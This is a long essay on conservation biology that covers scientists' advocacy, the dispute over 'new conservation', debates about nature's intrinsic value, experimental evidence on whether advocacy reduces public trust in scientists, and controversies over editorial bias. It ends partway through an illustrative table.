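Garrard and colleagues want scientists to be more open about these judgements. They suggest that ecologists ask themselves who is paying for their research, which methods their laboratory favours and what they care about, and then disclose what is relevant. They also rely on a diverse community to correct individual biases. Before the 1970s, most primatologists thought that males dominated primate societies. Women who then entered the field studied females more and overturned this belief. Conservation biology is unlikely to get this kind of correction on its central value, because few people who don't care whether species survive will join it.

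### The comparison with medicine

Garrard and colleagues also point out that campaigning is normal in medicine. The American Medical Association has campaigned for seat belts and against smoking, and few people think less of medical research for it. In *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges*, Gregory, Bridle and Wilson (2024) ask why people are so much more alarmed when conservation scientists share goals for the planet's health than when medical experts share clear goals for public health. Two of the three work for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity that employs about 60 scientists and also campaigns.

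Some supporters of open advocacy propose the role of "Honest Advocate", a scientist who recommends one course of action based on the evidence and is open about any personal motives. They cite research showing that two European Union nature laws had protected birds well. The findings helped defenders of the laws resist attempts to weaken them. They concede that the role is riskier for some scientists than for others. Young researchers may damage their careers by speaking as freely as professors with permanent jobs can, so officials hear mostly from scientists whose jobs are secure.

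A likely answer to their question is that doctors and patients usually want the same thing. A patient with a broken leg wants it to heal and can refuse the treatment. Odenbaugh notes that a doctor recommends treatment based on the patient's needs, while an advocate in his sense also recommends policies based on the advocate's own values. A rancher who loses calves to wolves may not want wolves nearby, and has no equivalent right to refuse them.

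Conservation professionals are also deeply divided about the underlying purpose of conservation, according to *Finding Purpose in the Conservation of Biodiversity* (Vucetich, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021). *When science overreaches*, a Daily Maverick opinion article (2026), criticizes the ecologists Jeanetta Selier and Sam Ferreira for moving from science to the ethical position that nature matters mainly for its usefulness to people, without defending that position. The complaint about overreach therefore doesn't come only from people who want less conservation.

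One could reply, citing the American Medical Association's campaigns, that conservation is more like public health than a visit to the doctor. Governments never asked each driver to consent to seat-belt laws, but most drivers want to survive a crash, so these laws serve an aim they already have. Smoking bans in bars are a closer match, because they restrict smokers partly to protect the staff. A rule against felling an owl's forest likewise restricts a landowner for the sake of others. But those others include owls, and people disagree much more about what they owe owls than about what they owe bar staff. Noss might answer that the owl is the patient and that biologists should speak for it because it can't speak for itself, but this would not persuade a landowner who doesn't think owls have that kind of claim.

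A better reply is that the law can provide the consent. Beier, writing for the Endangered Species Coalition, described using science to recover species as "simply helping the government obey the law". An elected legislature can commit people to an aim they reject, as it does when it spends their taxes. Congress made the conservation of endangered species a national aim in 1973, so a biologist who helps write a recovery plan doesn't need every rancher's agreement.

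The Endangered Species Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, as the argument over the owl's recovery plan showed, and it gives no authority to biologists in countries without such a law. It also can't justify everything that American biologists campaign for. When the society's North American section campaigned in 2025 against changes to the rules under the Act, its members were trying to influence those rules. They had the same right to do so as any other citizens, including the landowners on the other side.

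## Whether nature should be protected for itself or for people

Ehrenfeld defined conservation biology by its goal, so biologists who agree on every fact about a forest can still disagree about what conservation is for. In the early 2010s, a few prominent conservationists proposed that it should serve people as well as other species. This approach became known as "new conservation", and Soulé thought its proponents had abandoned the field's mission.

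Kareiva and Marvier (2012) set out the proposal in *What Is Conservation Science?*, published in the same journal as Soulé's essay. Kareiva was then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, and Marvier is an ecologist at Santa Clara University. They agreed that conservation is a crisis discipline and wrote that Soulé's four functional postulates were as true as ever, but they no longer thought these were the most important ones. Soulé had begun with species that evolved together, but many places now hold mixtures of native and introduced species that have had little time to evolve together. They also put more weight on recovery and on "working landscapes", where people farm, fish and cut timber, than on the thresholds and reserves Soulé had stressed.

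Their own list of facts begins with the claim that no place is free of human influence, since even whales in remote Arctic seas carry pesticides in their flesh. They added that people and other species depend on the same ecosystems. For example, clearing mangroves can raise the death toll from a hurricane. They also cited the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities will limit their own use of a forest or fishery if they can see the benefit and prevent most cheating. Where both conditions hold, conservationists can leave many decisions to local people instead of relying on state bans.

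Soulé had named things he considered good, but Kareiva and Marvier replaced his values with "practical statements of what conservation should do in order to succeed". They wrote that conservationists should work in landscapes that people have altered, win public support, cooperate with corporations and pursue economic goals alongside biological ones. These are mostly claims about what works, so evidence could show that they are wrong. Only the fifth statement, that conservation must respect human rights and treat people fairly, is plainly a value. Kareiva and Marvier didn't argue that Soulé's values were false, and said they had no wish to undermine ethical reasons for conservation.

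Kareiva and Marvier's case for human welfare was partly political. In 1984, 61% of Americans told Gallup that protecting the environment should come before economic growth, but only 36% said so in 2011. They concluded from this decline that conservation would lose support unless it also dealt with jobs and poverty. The later poll came soon after a severe recession, so some of the decline may have been temporary.

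They wanted to work with companies because a few large ones control so much land, mining and trade. Their best example is the Marine Stewardship Council, which Unilever and the World Wildlife Fund founded in 1997 to certify well-managed fisheries. By 2010 it had certified 12% of the world's wild seafood catch for human consumption. That figure shows that companies will take part, but it doesn't measure the effect on fish numbers. For inhabited landscapes, they pointed to Keoladeo National Park in India, where banning livestock grazing made the habitat much worse.

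Kareiva and Marvier asked for strategies that "simultaneously maximize" biodiversity and human well-being, which is rarely possible if taken literally. A hypothetical valley might have 80 bird species and no income as forest, 60 species and $200,000 a year as shaded coffee, and 15 species and $250,000 a year as open fields. Changing from fields to shaded coffee would add 45 species and cost a fifth of the income, which many villagers might accept. Restoring the whole forest would add 20 more species but cost the remaining $200,000 a year, and the instruction to maximize both is no help in choosing between coffee and forest. Kareiva and Marvier acknowledged such trade-offs and hoped that better planning would make them smaller.

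### Soulé's reply and the quarrel

Soulé (2013) replied in *Conservation Biology* with an editorial, *The "New Conservation"*. His main target was *Conservation in the Anthropocene*, a blunter 2011 essay by Kareiva, Marvier and Robert Lalasz, published by the Breakthrough Institute. The essay proposed that conservationists stop pursuing biodiversity "for biodiversity's sake" and instead improve the natural systems that benefit the most people, especially the poor. Soulé considered this a humanitarian movement that "does not deserve to be labeled conservation".

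He wrote that there was no evidence that people become kinder to nature as they grow richer. Richer people consume more, and rich countries protect their own forests in ways that harm forests elsewhere. Kareiva and Marvier had cited research in which concern for the environment generally rose with wealth. Both claims can be true, because a rich family may worry more about forests than a poor one and still use more wood.

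Soulé also expected that landscapes managed for people would have no room for lions, elephants or crocodiles, which help regulate many ecosystems. He predicted that new conservation would hasten ecological collapse and wipe out thousands of kinds of plants and animals. His worry about dangerous animals is reasonable, since few farmers want lions nearby. But his larger prediction depends on the new approach replacing parks, and Kareiva and Marvier had written in 2012 that conservationists should certainly not abandon them. Finally, Soulé objected that people who gave to The Nature Conservancy expected it to help wild creatures, so spending their gifts on economic development would betray them.

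The dispute soon became personal. According to *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Soulé, E. O. Wilson and others wrote to the Conservancy's president in 2013, complaining that Kareiva's views were "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". The next year Stuart Pimm, in the journal *Biological Conservation*, likened him to a prostitute doing industry's bidding. Kareiva had once testified for environmental groups trying to protect the northern spotted owl. He remembered loggers at the back of the courtroom with children on their laps, holding signs that accused him of caring more about owls than about their children.

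In November 2014, Tallis and Lubchenco (2014) published *A call for inclusive conservation* in *Nature*, with 238 co-signatories. Heather Tallis was lead scientist at The Nature Conservancy, and Jane Lubchenco had headed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. They said the fight was discouraging funders and that a few people, nearly all of them men, had dominated it. They asked conservationists to accept every reason for protecting nature and to use whichever one suited the audience. Marvier signed, and so did Paul Ehrlich, who had taught Soulé at Stanford. Soulé and Kareiva did not sign. A week later, both spoke at the same conference in Tacoma, Washington, before about 600 young ecologists, and avoided the dispute.

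### Whether intrinsic value can guide a decision

Matching the argument to the audience can help persuade people, but it doesn't help a manager divide a budget. *Why Intrinsic Value Is a Poor Basis for Conservation Decisions* (Maguire and Justus, 2008) and *Buying into conservation* (Justus, Colyvan and colleagues, 2009) argue that intrinsic value doesn't help either. Knowing that a frog and an orchid both have value in themselves doesn't show a manager which to save when there is money for only one. Instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else, is easier to compare. A wetland that prevents $3 million of flood damage a year is worth more to a town than one that prevents $1 million.

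People also mean different things by intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes value that depends only on a thing's own properties, value that people give a thing for its own sake, and value that would exist even if there were nobody to value anything. Rarity doesn't count under the first definition, because whether an owl is rare depends on how many other owls there are. Under the second, a species could lose its intrinsic value if people stopped caring about it. Biologists also disagree about the idea. Ehrenfeld told David Takacs that he believed in the intrinsic value of biological diversity but couldn't prove it, while the ecologist Daniel Janzen called the idea a contradiction in terms.

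Critics of intrinsic value have partly answered the objection about budgets. Colyvan and colleagues (2010) distinguish intrinsic value from infinite value and from incommensurable value, which people can't measure on a common scale. If the frog had infinite value, a plan with a 1% chance of saving it would score as well as one with a 90% chance, so the scores couldn't guide a decision. But the frog can have value in itself without having infinite value.

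Defenders also point out that people have intrinsic value, and hospitals still decide whom to treat first. Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson (2015), in *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom*, argue that caring about nature for itself doesn't prevent anyone from caring about people. According to *Conserving for nature's sake or our own?* (2015), they suggest settling conflicts with the principles people already use among themselves, such as a balance of fairness, need and equality. The hospital example shows that we can set priorities among things that have intrinsic value. It is less helpful for deciding what those priorities should be, because hospitals can start from the idea that patients count equally, and there is no similar agreement on how much a frog counts compared with an orchid or a farmer.

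Planners can sometimes narrow their options without a common scale by rejecting any plan that is dominated, meaning that another plan is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of Texas in which planners looked for reserve networks that represented each vertebrate species ten times. They found 32 and compared them by economic cost and by the number of people living on the land. All but two were dominated. One of the remaining two was cheaper, and the other covered land with fewer residents. The method eliminated 30 networks without weighing cost against the number of residents, but someone still had to choose between the last two.

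Brister, Rohwer and Weber (2026), in *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation*, think there is no common measure for comparing the different values of nature. They recommend protecting a mixture of sites, so that if one kind of site has beauty and another has many species, a region can keep some of each. They would let communities settle conflicts between values case by case, without deciding which value is superior. This approach is sensible for a region with many sites, but it is less useful to a town deciding whether to flood its only valley.

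### Whether the two ethics lead to the same policies

The philosopher Bryan Norton argued in 1991 that the dispute matters less in practice than it seems. His "convergence hypothesis" holds that policies serving people's interests, if those interests are broad and extend far into the future, will be much the same as policies that protect nature for its own sake. For example, someone who cares only about the village a mangrove forest shelters and someone who cares only about the crabs living in it will both want to keep the forest.

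In Michigan Tech's *Conserving for Nature's Sake or Our Own?*, John Vucetich says that people who think only humans matter will make very different conservation decisions from those who also value nature for itself. The difference is clearest for species that do little for people, and Vucetich and colleagues say many endangered species are like this. If a frog lives on one hill and nobody would notice its loss, a person who cares only about human welfare has little reason to pay to protect the hill. Norton's defenders can reply that people benefit from knowing the frog exists, or that their descendants might. But if every wish to save a species counts as a human interest, Norton's hypothesis becomes true by definition. It is more useful as a prediction that the two ethics will usually agree, with exceptions that researchers can look for.

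In *What is the future of conservation?* (2014), Doak, Bakker and colleagues object that new conservation rests on ethical assumptions and lacks supporting data. They add that anyone who cared only about human welfare should give to Oxfam instead of The Nature Conservancy. This last argument is a fair challenge to the 2011 essay but a weaker one to the 2012 paper, which called for both protecting nature and improving human welfare.

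A separate question is whether appeals to human benefit win more support. An article in The Conversation reports surveys in which 82% of Ohioans and 81% of American adults agreed that wildlife has intrinsic value. The researchers took this as evidence against the assumption that people value nature only for what it gives them. They are probably right, but respondents could agree without giving anything up. The Gallup question was harder because it made people choose between the environment and economic growth.

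### What conservationists believe

The largest survey of conservationists found them less divided than the debate had suggested. For *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*, Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2019) asked 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries how far they agreed with 38 statements. Using factor analysis, which groups statements that the same people tend to agree with, they found three underlying attitudes. "People-centred conservation" gives local people a role and a share of the benefits. "Science-led ecocentrism" favours protecting species and ecosystems on scientific grounds. "Conservation through capitalism" favours markets and corporate partners.

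Sandbrook and colleagues found that respondents formed one broad cluster. Had most been followers of either Soulé or Kareiva, there would have been two, one scoring high on people-centred conservation and capitalism and low on science-led ecocentrism, and the other the reverse. Only 5.4% of respondents opposed people-centred conservation and 2.3% opposed science-led ecocentrism, so most supported both. Capitalism was more divisive, with 28.1% opposed. The University of Cambridge reports that 84% thought corporations could be a positive force, yet 73% thought that economic arguments might displace other motives for protecting species.

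The survey's respondents came through a shared online link, and too many of them were highly educated people from rich, English-speaking countries. More seriously, respondents never had to choose between goals. Soulé and Kareiva could both have agreed that people deserve a voice and that science should set goals, but would still have disagreed about how to spend the Conservancy's money.

The survey also found that respondents from Africa, Asia and Latin America tended to be more people-centred and less ecocentric than those from Europe, North America and Oceania. The best-known participants in the dispute were senior North Americans, so it left out many of the people who work where most species live.

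Kareiva and Marvier's call for more social science partly described a change already under way in the field. In *Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading* (2020), Hintzen, Papadopoulou and colleagues used software to sort about 32,000 articles from 2000 to 2014 by topic. They found that a large group of papers on society and policy appeared in the conservation journals after 2005.

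### People moved out of parks

Soulé did not include the rights of people who live where biologists want a park among his values, although he did tell planners to consider them. In the 2009 book *Conservation Refugees*, the journalist Mark Dowie reported that Indigenous peoples had occupied or regularly used about half the land that conservationists selected for protection over the previous century. The figure doesn't measure how many of them had to leave. Kareiva and Marvier wrote that the people conservationists had pushed off their land were overwhelmingly poor and politically weak, and called this unacceptable.

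Evictions can also harm the wildlife they are meant to protect. Issues in Science and Technology cites a 2013 review of African parks in which local people had killed wildlife in protest.

Doak and colleagues reply that conservation organizations have worked for decades to avoid such injustices. That may be a good defence of current practice, but proposals for much larger park systems raise the issue again. E. O. Wilson and others want to protect half the Earth, which they say would save about 85% of remaining species. Critics answer that strict protection on that scale would harm Indigenous communities, who would probably not get control of the reserves. Defenders of the plan say that equality among people shouldn't take priority over justice for other species, and that people should live "justly and prudently on the remainder".

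Conservationists are split on this point. In the 2019 survey, 57% thought strict protected areas were necessary and 49% thought it was wrong to displace people to create them.

### The individual animal

Soulé kept animal welfare separate from conservation, and the compassionate conservation movement rejects that separation. Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation*, list the movement's four principles: do no harm, individuals matter, inclusivity, and peaceful coexistence. Inclusivity means that an animal's worth doesn't depend on whether its species is rare or native. The movement bases these principles on virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character traits it expresses, such as compassion, more than by its results. Its supporters therefore oppose killing sentient animals even when an introduced predator threatens a native species.

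Most traditional conservationists reply that refusing to kill can also be deadly, as when goats are left to eat the last plants of a species on an island or cats are left to eat the island's seabirds. Latombe and colleagues add that the movement gives little guidance on cases where killing some animals would reduce suffering overall. Under a rival approach, conservation welfare, people would choose whatever causes the least suffering, though this requires measuring suffering in wild animals.

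Latombe and colleagues use an imaginary case to show how these views differ. A lake is drying out, and its many beavers will die unless engineers divert a river, which would kill a smaller group living in the river. Someone who wants to minimize suffering would probably divert it. If the smaller group is the last of its species, Soulé's values favour leaving the river alone, while conservation welfare still favours saving the larger group. A compassionate conservationist might refuse to divert the river in either case because that would harm animals that were safe.

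The movement has had some influence on people who don't accept its ban on killing. *A global analysis of factors predicting conservationists' values* (Luque-Lora et al., 2022) cites surveys in which many conservationists wanted animals' welfare and the worth of their lives to affect how people treat animals. Soulé's sharp division between species and individuals is probably no longer typical of the field.

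### What more research could settle

Researchers could in principle settle several of these disputes. They can compare parks with and without residents to see which keep more species, and test whether certified fisheries leave more fish in the sea. They can also run experiments on whether hearing economic arguments makes people care less about moral ones. The answers will probably vary from place to place, which would count against recommending either parks or partnerships everywhere.

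Other disagreements would remain. Suppose that moving 300 families out of a valley would raise a rhinoceros population's chance of surviving for a century from 60% to 75%. Better data might change those figures, and finding that the move made no difference would end the argument. If the figures are right, Kareiva and Marvier's principle of human rights still rules out forcing the families to leave. Someone who gives more weight to the species may think the 15-point increase justifies forcing them out, if they receive good land elsewhere.

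*When and how to use Q methodology to understand perspectives* (Zabala, Sandbrook and Mukherjee, 2018) reviews 52 studies in which people ranked statements about conservation. In some cases, the two sides disagreed less than the researchers had expected, or shared the same values and differed only about methods. In others, the rankings showed that more scientific research would not resolve the conflict.

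## Whether advocacy costs scientists public trust

Lackey feared that scientists who campaign would make the public trust all scientists less, while Garrard and colleagues thought scientists' credibility was mostly safe. Researchers can test this part of the dispute. Most of the evidence comes from online experiments in the United States, in which people read a short text by or about a scientist and then rate that person. The scientists in these texts are mostly climate scientists, and none is a conservation biologist.

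### Advocacy in the journals

Conservation biologists first looked for advocacy in their own papers. In *Policy Advocacy in Science*, Scott, Rachlow and colleagues (2007) examined 270 research papers from six journals, published between 2000 and 2004. Three reviewers checked each paper for value-laden language and stated policy preferences. At least two reviewers found value-laden language in 94% of the papers, and 55% of the papers stated a preference. *Conservation Biology* had the most of both, with value-laden language in 58% of its papers' paragraphs and a policy preference in 25%.

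The 94% figure reflects a very strict standard, since the reviewers counted phrases such as "suffered from lower nesting success" as advocacy. Some reviewers also found far more advocacy than others, although they had practised together. The researchers, who included Lackey, used his definition of advocacy. The comparison between journals is more reliable, because the reviewers applied the same criteria to all six.

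Scott and colleagues also handed out 1,000 questionnaires at the society's 2006 meeting and got 305 back. About 70% of respondents thought *Conservation Biology* should publish research papers that advocate policies, though many added conditions, such as that the science must support the policy. Scott and colleagues wanted neutral language because they expected readers to discount findings that looked like advocacy. But they studied papers and biologists' opinions, and did not measure readers' trust.

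Much of the later debate also lacked such measurements. *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science* (Horton, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) analysed 136 publications from 1976 to 2012 on the tension between science and advocacy. On average, 51.2% of the coded text was about the risk to scientists' credibility, and 11.0% was about the risk to biodiversity. This imbalance is less damning because the publications were chosen for addressing that tension.

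Horton and colleagues follow Aristotle in dividing credibility into expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill. Their more useful finding is that biologists focus on the first two. Expertise took up 40.2% of the text and trustworthiness 34.0%, but goodwill only 8.1%. Neutral wording does little to reduce distrust caused by an apparent lack of goodwill. A rancher whose pasture becomes critical habitat for a warbler may believe that the biologist knows warblers and counts them honestly, and still distrust someone who doesn't seem to care what happens to the ranch.

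### A fictional scientist on Facebook

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview about climate change. The biography described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a television station, according to IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn't Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change*. The mildest post reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. Others discussed the pros and cons of several policies or called for action in general, and the two most specific argued for cutting emissions from coal plants and for building nuclear plants.

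One of the researchers describes the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Wilson was as credible when he argued for limits on coal plants as when he reported new evidence. According to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, his credibility fell slightly, and only when he argued for nuclear power. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

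A scientist can recommend a specific policy without losing credibility, though this seems to depend on the policy. But each participant saw only one post, not the interview itself, and participants considered all six posts more scientific than political. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned colleagues not to treat the result as a "green light" to say anything.

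The researchers also found no noticeable drop in the credibility of scientists in general, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. If the participants were split evenly among the posts, about 206 people read each one. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's answers vary. For 206 people this is 0.28. A fall of 0.1 would usually have escaped notice. That hardly matters to Dr Wilson, but it might matter if it applied to every scientist in the country.

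The same team then tested other subjects in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), giving 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions only described the risks, while others added a mild or controversial proposal. Dr Wilson's credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale when he called for compulsory flu shots, and rose by 0.26 when he called for limits on coastal development. The controversial proposals on marijuana and climate made no clear difference to his credibility, and mild proposals never lowered it. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed errors in the data, but those two figures and the conclusions did not change.

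Beall and colleagues suggest that people reacted to how much a proposal would affect them, since a flu-shot law applies to everyone but few people own coastal land. If they are right, national samples are a poor guide to conservation disputes, because a rule that protects an owl's forest may cost a few landowners a great deal and everyone else almost nothing. A biologist who supports such a rule could lose the trust of a whole county without visibly changing the national average.

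The flu result also counts against Garrard and colleagues' view that the main risk comes from poorly supported claims. Wilson lost credibility even though the article said that his research and that of many other experts supported the shots. Avoiding recommendations doesn't guarantee that scientists will keep the public's trust either. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) reports that scientists who describe the risks of a contested subject can change what people think of their politics and credibility.

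Participants found Wilson more credible when they thought he wanted to serve the public, which fits the point about goodwill. Real scientists can't assume people believe this about them. *There is not one public* (2026) cites a 2016 survey in which only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

### Marches and arrests

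Recent experiments have tested protest, which is more confrontational than a newspaper article. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that led to arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others the scientist joined it, and in the rest only ordinary citizens took part. Joining the protest did not lower the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists in general. It also did not change readers' support for oil and gas drilling.

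When measuring the scientist's own credibility, though, Dablander and colleagues could compare only a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, and both are advocates. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, included a scientist who did neither. Each participant read two profiles, only one of them an activist's. In the first study, 491 Americans compared a scientist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. In the second, run in September 2025, 636 Americans compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research.

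In both studies, participants rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical. The second study also found less trust in the activist's field, which gives some support to Lackey's fear that the public also blames an activist's colleagues. The effects were small. Thürmer and colleagues planned the second study around an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size found in the first. With an effect of that size and ratings that followed a bell curve, about 56% of people would rate the activist lower than the other scientist and 44% would rate them higher.

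In the first study's profile, the activist scientist went to rallies, but also did research closely aligned with their politics and saw no strong divide between the two. The study therefore can't show whether the rallies or the remark about politics reduced the scientist's credibility. An activist who kept research and politics clearly separate, as Lackey advised, might have lost less credibility.

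### *Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate

The largest loss of trust in these experiments followed the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for US president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021 and told half of them about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design.

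News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and there was little sign that anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

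Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, between a seventh and a quarter of the fall in their trust in *Nature* itself. A fall that small would probably have gone undetected in Kotcher's experiment. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of a loss for scientists in general.

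The damage was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that the surprised supporters were learning something new about the journal, not just reacting to a reminder of politics. A society already known for campaigning may therefore lose less trust with each new campaign, though partly because it has already lost the trust of people who object to campaigning.

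The experiment concerned endorsing a candidate rather than advocating a policy, so it doesn't show what happens when biologists support a habitat rule. But endorsement and policy advocacy can be hard to separate. Thürmer and colleagues cite surveys from before and after the 2017 March for Science, in which liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. When the Society for Conservation Biology's North American section campaigns against a government's changes to the Endangered Species Act, voters who support that government may see it as a campaign against their party.

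### What people say they want

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and was not low in any country. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale on questions like this, so roughly half agreed. Conservatives were less favourable. In a US survey cited by Thürmer and colleagues, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

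These results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of trust in scientists, but they don't show that advocacy is harmless, because trust might have been higher without it. Cologna and colleagues also asked about scientists as a single group, a practice that *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* (2024) criticizes. Conservation biologists might well be more or less trusted than chemists. The survey does suggest that people doubt scientists' concern for others and openness more than their competence. While 78% of people thought scientists were qualified, only 56% thought most of them were concerned about people's well-being, and only 42% thought they paid attention to others' views.

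People can also want politicians to rely on science without wanting scientists to get involved in politics. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that the share of Germans surveyed who said political decisions should be based on science rose from 55.6% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020. Over the same months, Germans became more likely to say that it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics. The first survey asked about climate protests and the later ones about the pandemic, so the different subjects may explain some of the change. Together, the two opinions come close to the role that Lackey recommended.

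### From one post to decades of campaigning

The evidence shows that advocacy can reduce public trust in scientists, even when it is honest and well supported, but does not always do so. A climate scientist who recommends a popular policy probably risks little. Endorsing an unpopular policy, joining civil disobedience or taking part in party politics is riskier, and trust falls mostly among people who already disagree.

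These experiments are very different from the situation in conservation biology, whose main society has campaigned for years. Participants had never heard of Dr Wilson, and no timber company replied to him. The experiments may exaggerate the effect of a statement, because participants had to read something that most people would never have seen. They may also miss an effect that builds up. If each year of campaigning lowered trust in a field by 0.02 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect one year's loss. If the loss were permanent, thirty years of campaigning would lower trust by 0.6 standard deviations, nearly as much as *Nature*'s reputation for impartiality fell among Trump supporters. If half of the accumulated loss faded every year, the total would never exceed 0.04. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because participants in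 these experiments answered questions only once.

One well-documented case of open persuasion in conservation concerns officials rather than the public. In 2010 a panel under the ecologist John Lawton told the British government that England's nature reserves were too small and isolated, and summed up its advice as "More, Bigger, Better, Joined". Ministers adopted the approach within a year, although a report with similar advice had made little impression a decade earlier. Rose, Brotherton and colleagues (2016), in *Honest advocacy for nature*, attribute this partly to good science and timing, and partly to how the panel presented its case. Its report used terms such as "economy" and "ecosystem services" 64 times and "intrinsic" three times. The persuasion evidently didn't put ministers off, although they had inherited the review from the previous government. Rose and colleagues interviewed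 35 people involved in policy and conservation, but did not survey the farmers whose land the plan might affect.

Scientists also need the trust of their colleagues. *Advocacy* (2025), based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats this as a separate concern from public trust. None of the experiments on the public measures colleagues' trust.

A better test would involve people whose livelihoods a biologist's findings affect, such as landowners in counties where a species might soon be listed. Some would hear only a count of the animals. Others would hear the same count and what meeting a given target would require, and others the count along with the biologist's open recommendation and the values behind it. Half of each group would also hear an opponent's reply. Researchers would ask whether people believed the count, and how much they trusted that biologist, conservation biologists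 and scientists in general. They would repeat the messages and questions over a year or more. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 1,570 people in each group, so the study would have to cover many counties. Another group should hear nothing from any biologist, because Gregory and colleagues suggest that staying silent about a serious threat might damage scientists' credibility as much as advocacy does.

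A one-year study could show whether the loss of trust fades, but not how thirty years of campaigning have affected trust. Measuring that would take repeated surveys of trust in conservation biologists specifically, over many years, in countries where their professional societies campaign and in countries where they don't.

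## Whether the mission biases what gets published

A shared cause could distort what biologists publish, even if the public trusted every biologist who campaigns. Someone who wants a forest saved may look harder for faults in a paper that makes the forest seem safe. Two disputes, in 2012 and 2013, raised this worry about the field's editors and reviewers.

Erica Fleishman, who had helped revise the Society for Conservation Biology's code of ethics, became editor of its journal, *Conservation Biology*, in January 2010. The three previous editors had served for six, four and twelve years, according to a society newsletter (2009). Fleishman lost the job in 2012 after trying to remove advocacy statements from research papers, according to a *Science* report quoted in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The society praised the journal's "thorough and meticulous" editorial process in its *2012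 Annual Report* (2012), on a page that doesn't mention the change of editor.

The order of events doesn't prove that the requests to authors caused the dismissal. If they did, the society was defending its authors' freedom to recommend policies. About 70% of the members who answered the 2006 questionnaire wanted the journal to allow such recommendations. Cutting a recommendation from the end of a paper doesn't change the data, so the case is weak evidence that the journal's findings were biased. In 2012 the journal published both the call to protect half of nature and Wilhere's criticism of hidden advocacy.

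The second dispute was over a finding that small patches of vegetation were not, on average, losing plant species. The Canadian ecologist Mark Vellend sent the analysis to *Nature* in 2013. The first reviewer granted that the paper carefully limited its claim to local scales, but expected reporters to miss this and announce that biodiversity wasn't declining. The reviewer thought it "important not to pave the way for that conclusion". *Nature* rejected the paper, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it that October. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* found no sign that it confused the public.

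*Nature* rejects most of the papers it receives and might have rejected this one anyway. Vellend worried more about reviewers who shared this reviewer's fear but didn't write it down. They could judge the statistics a little more harshly, and neither the author nor the editor would know why.

### What the plant surveys found

The paper addressed an argument for conservation based on experiments. Ecologists had shown that small plots sown with more plant species produce more plant growth and take up more nutrients. Many concluded that biodiversity loss was already impairing ecosystems in general, which would be true only if small patches of real vegetation were losing species.

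Vellend, Baeten and colleagues (2013), in *Global meta-analysis reveals no net change in local-scale plant biodiversity over time*, tested this with repeated surveys of more than 16,000 plots, taken from 168 studies. Half of the plots were smaller than about 44 square metres. If a survey found $S_1$ species in a plot and a later one found $S_2$, after $t$ decades, the rate of change was

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{S_2}{S_1}.$$

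A plot that went from 20 species to 24 in twenty years would score 0.09, a gain of roughly 10% a decade. The average score across the studies was close to zero. Species numbers fell by more than a fifth in 8% of the data sets and rose by more than a fifth in 15%.

Vellend and colleagues accepted that species are dying out worldwide far faster than the background rate. The number of species in one place can stay level while this happens, because species arriving from elsewhere may replace those that disappear. Suppose the world consists of three islands and each letter stands for a plant species.

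| Island | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| East | A, B, C | B, C, D |
| North | D, E, F | C, D, E |
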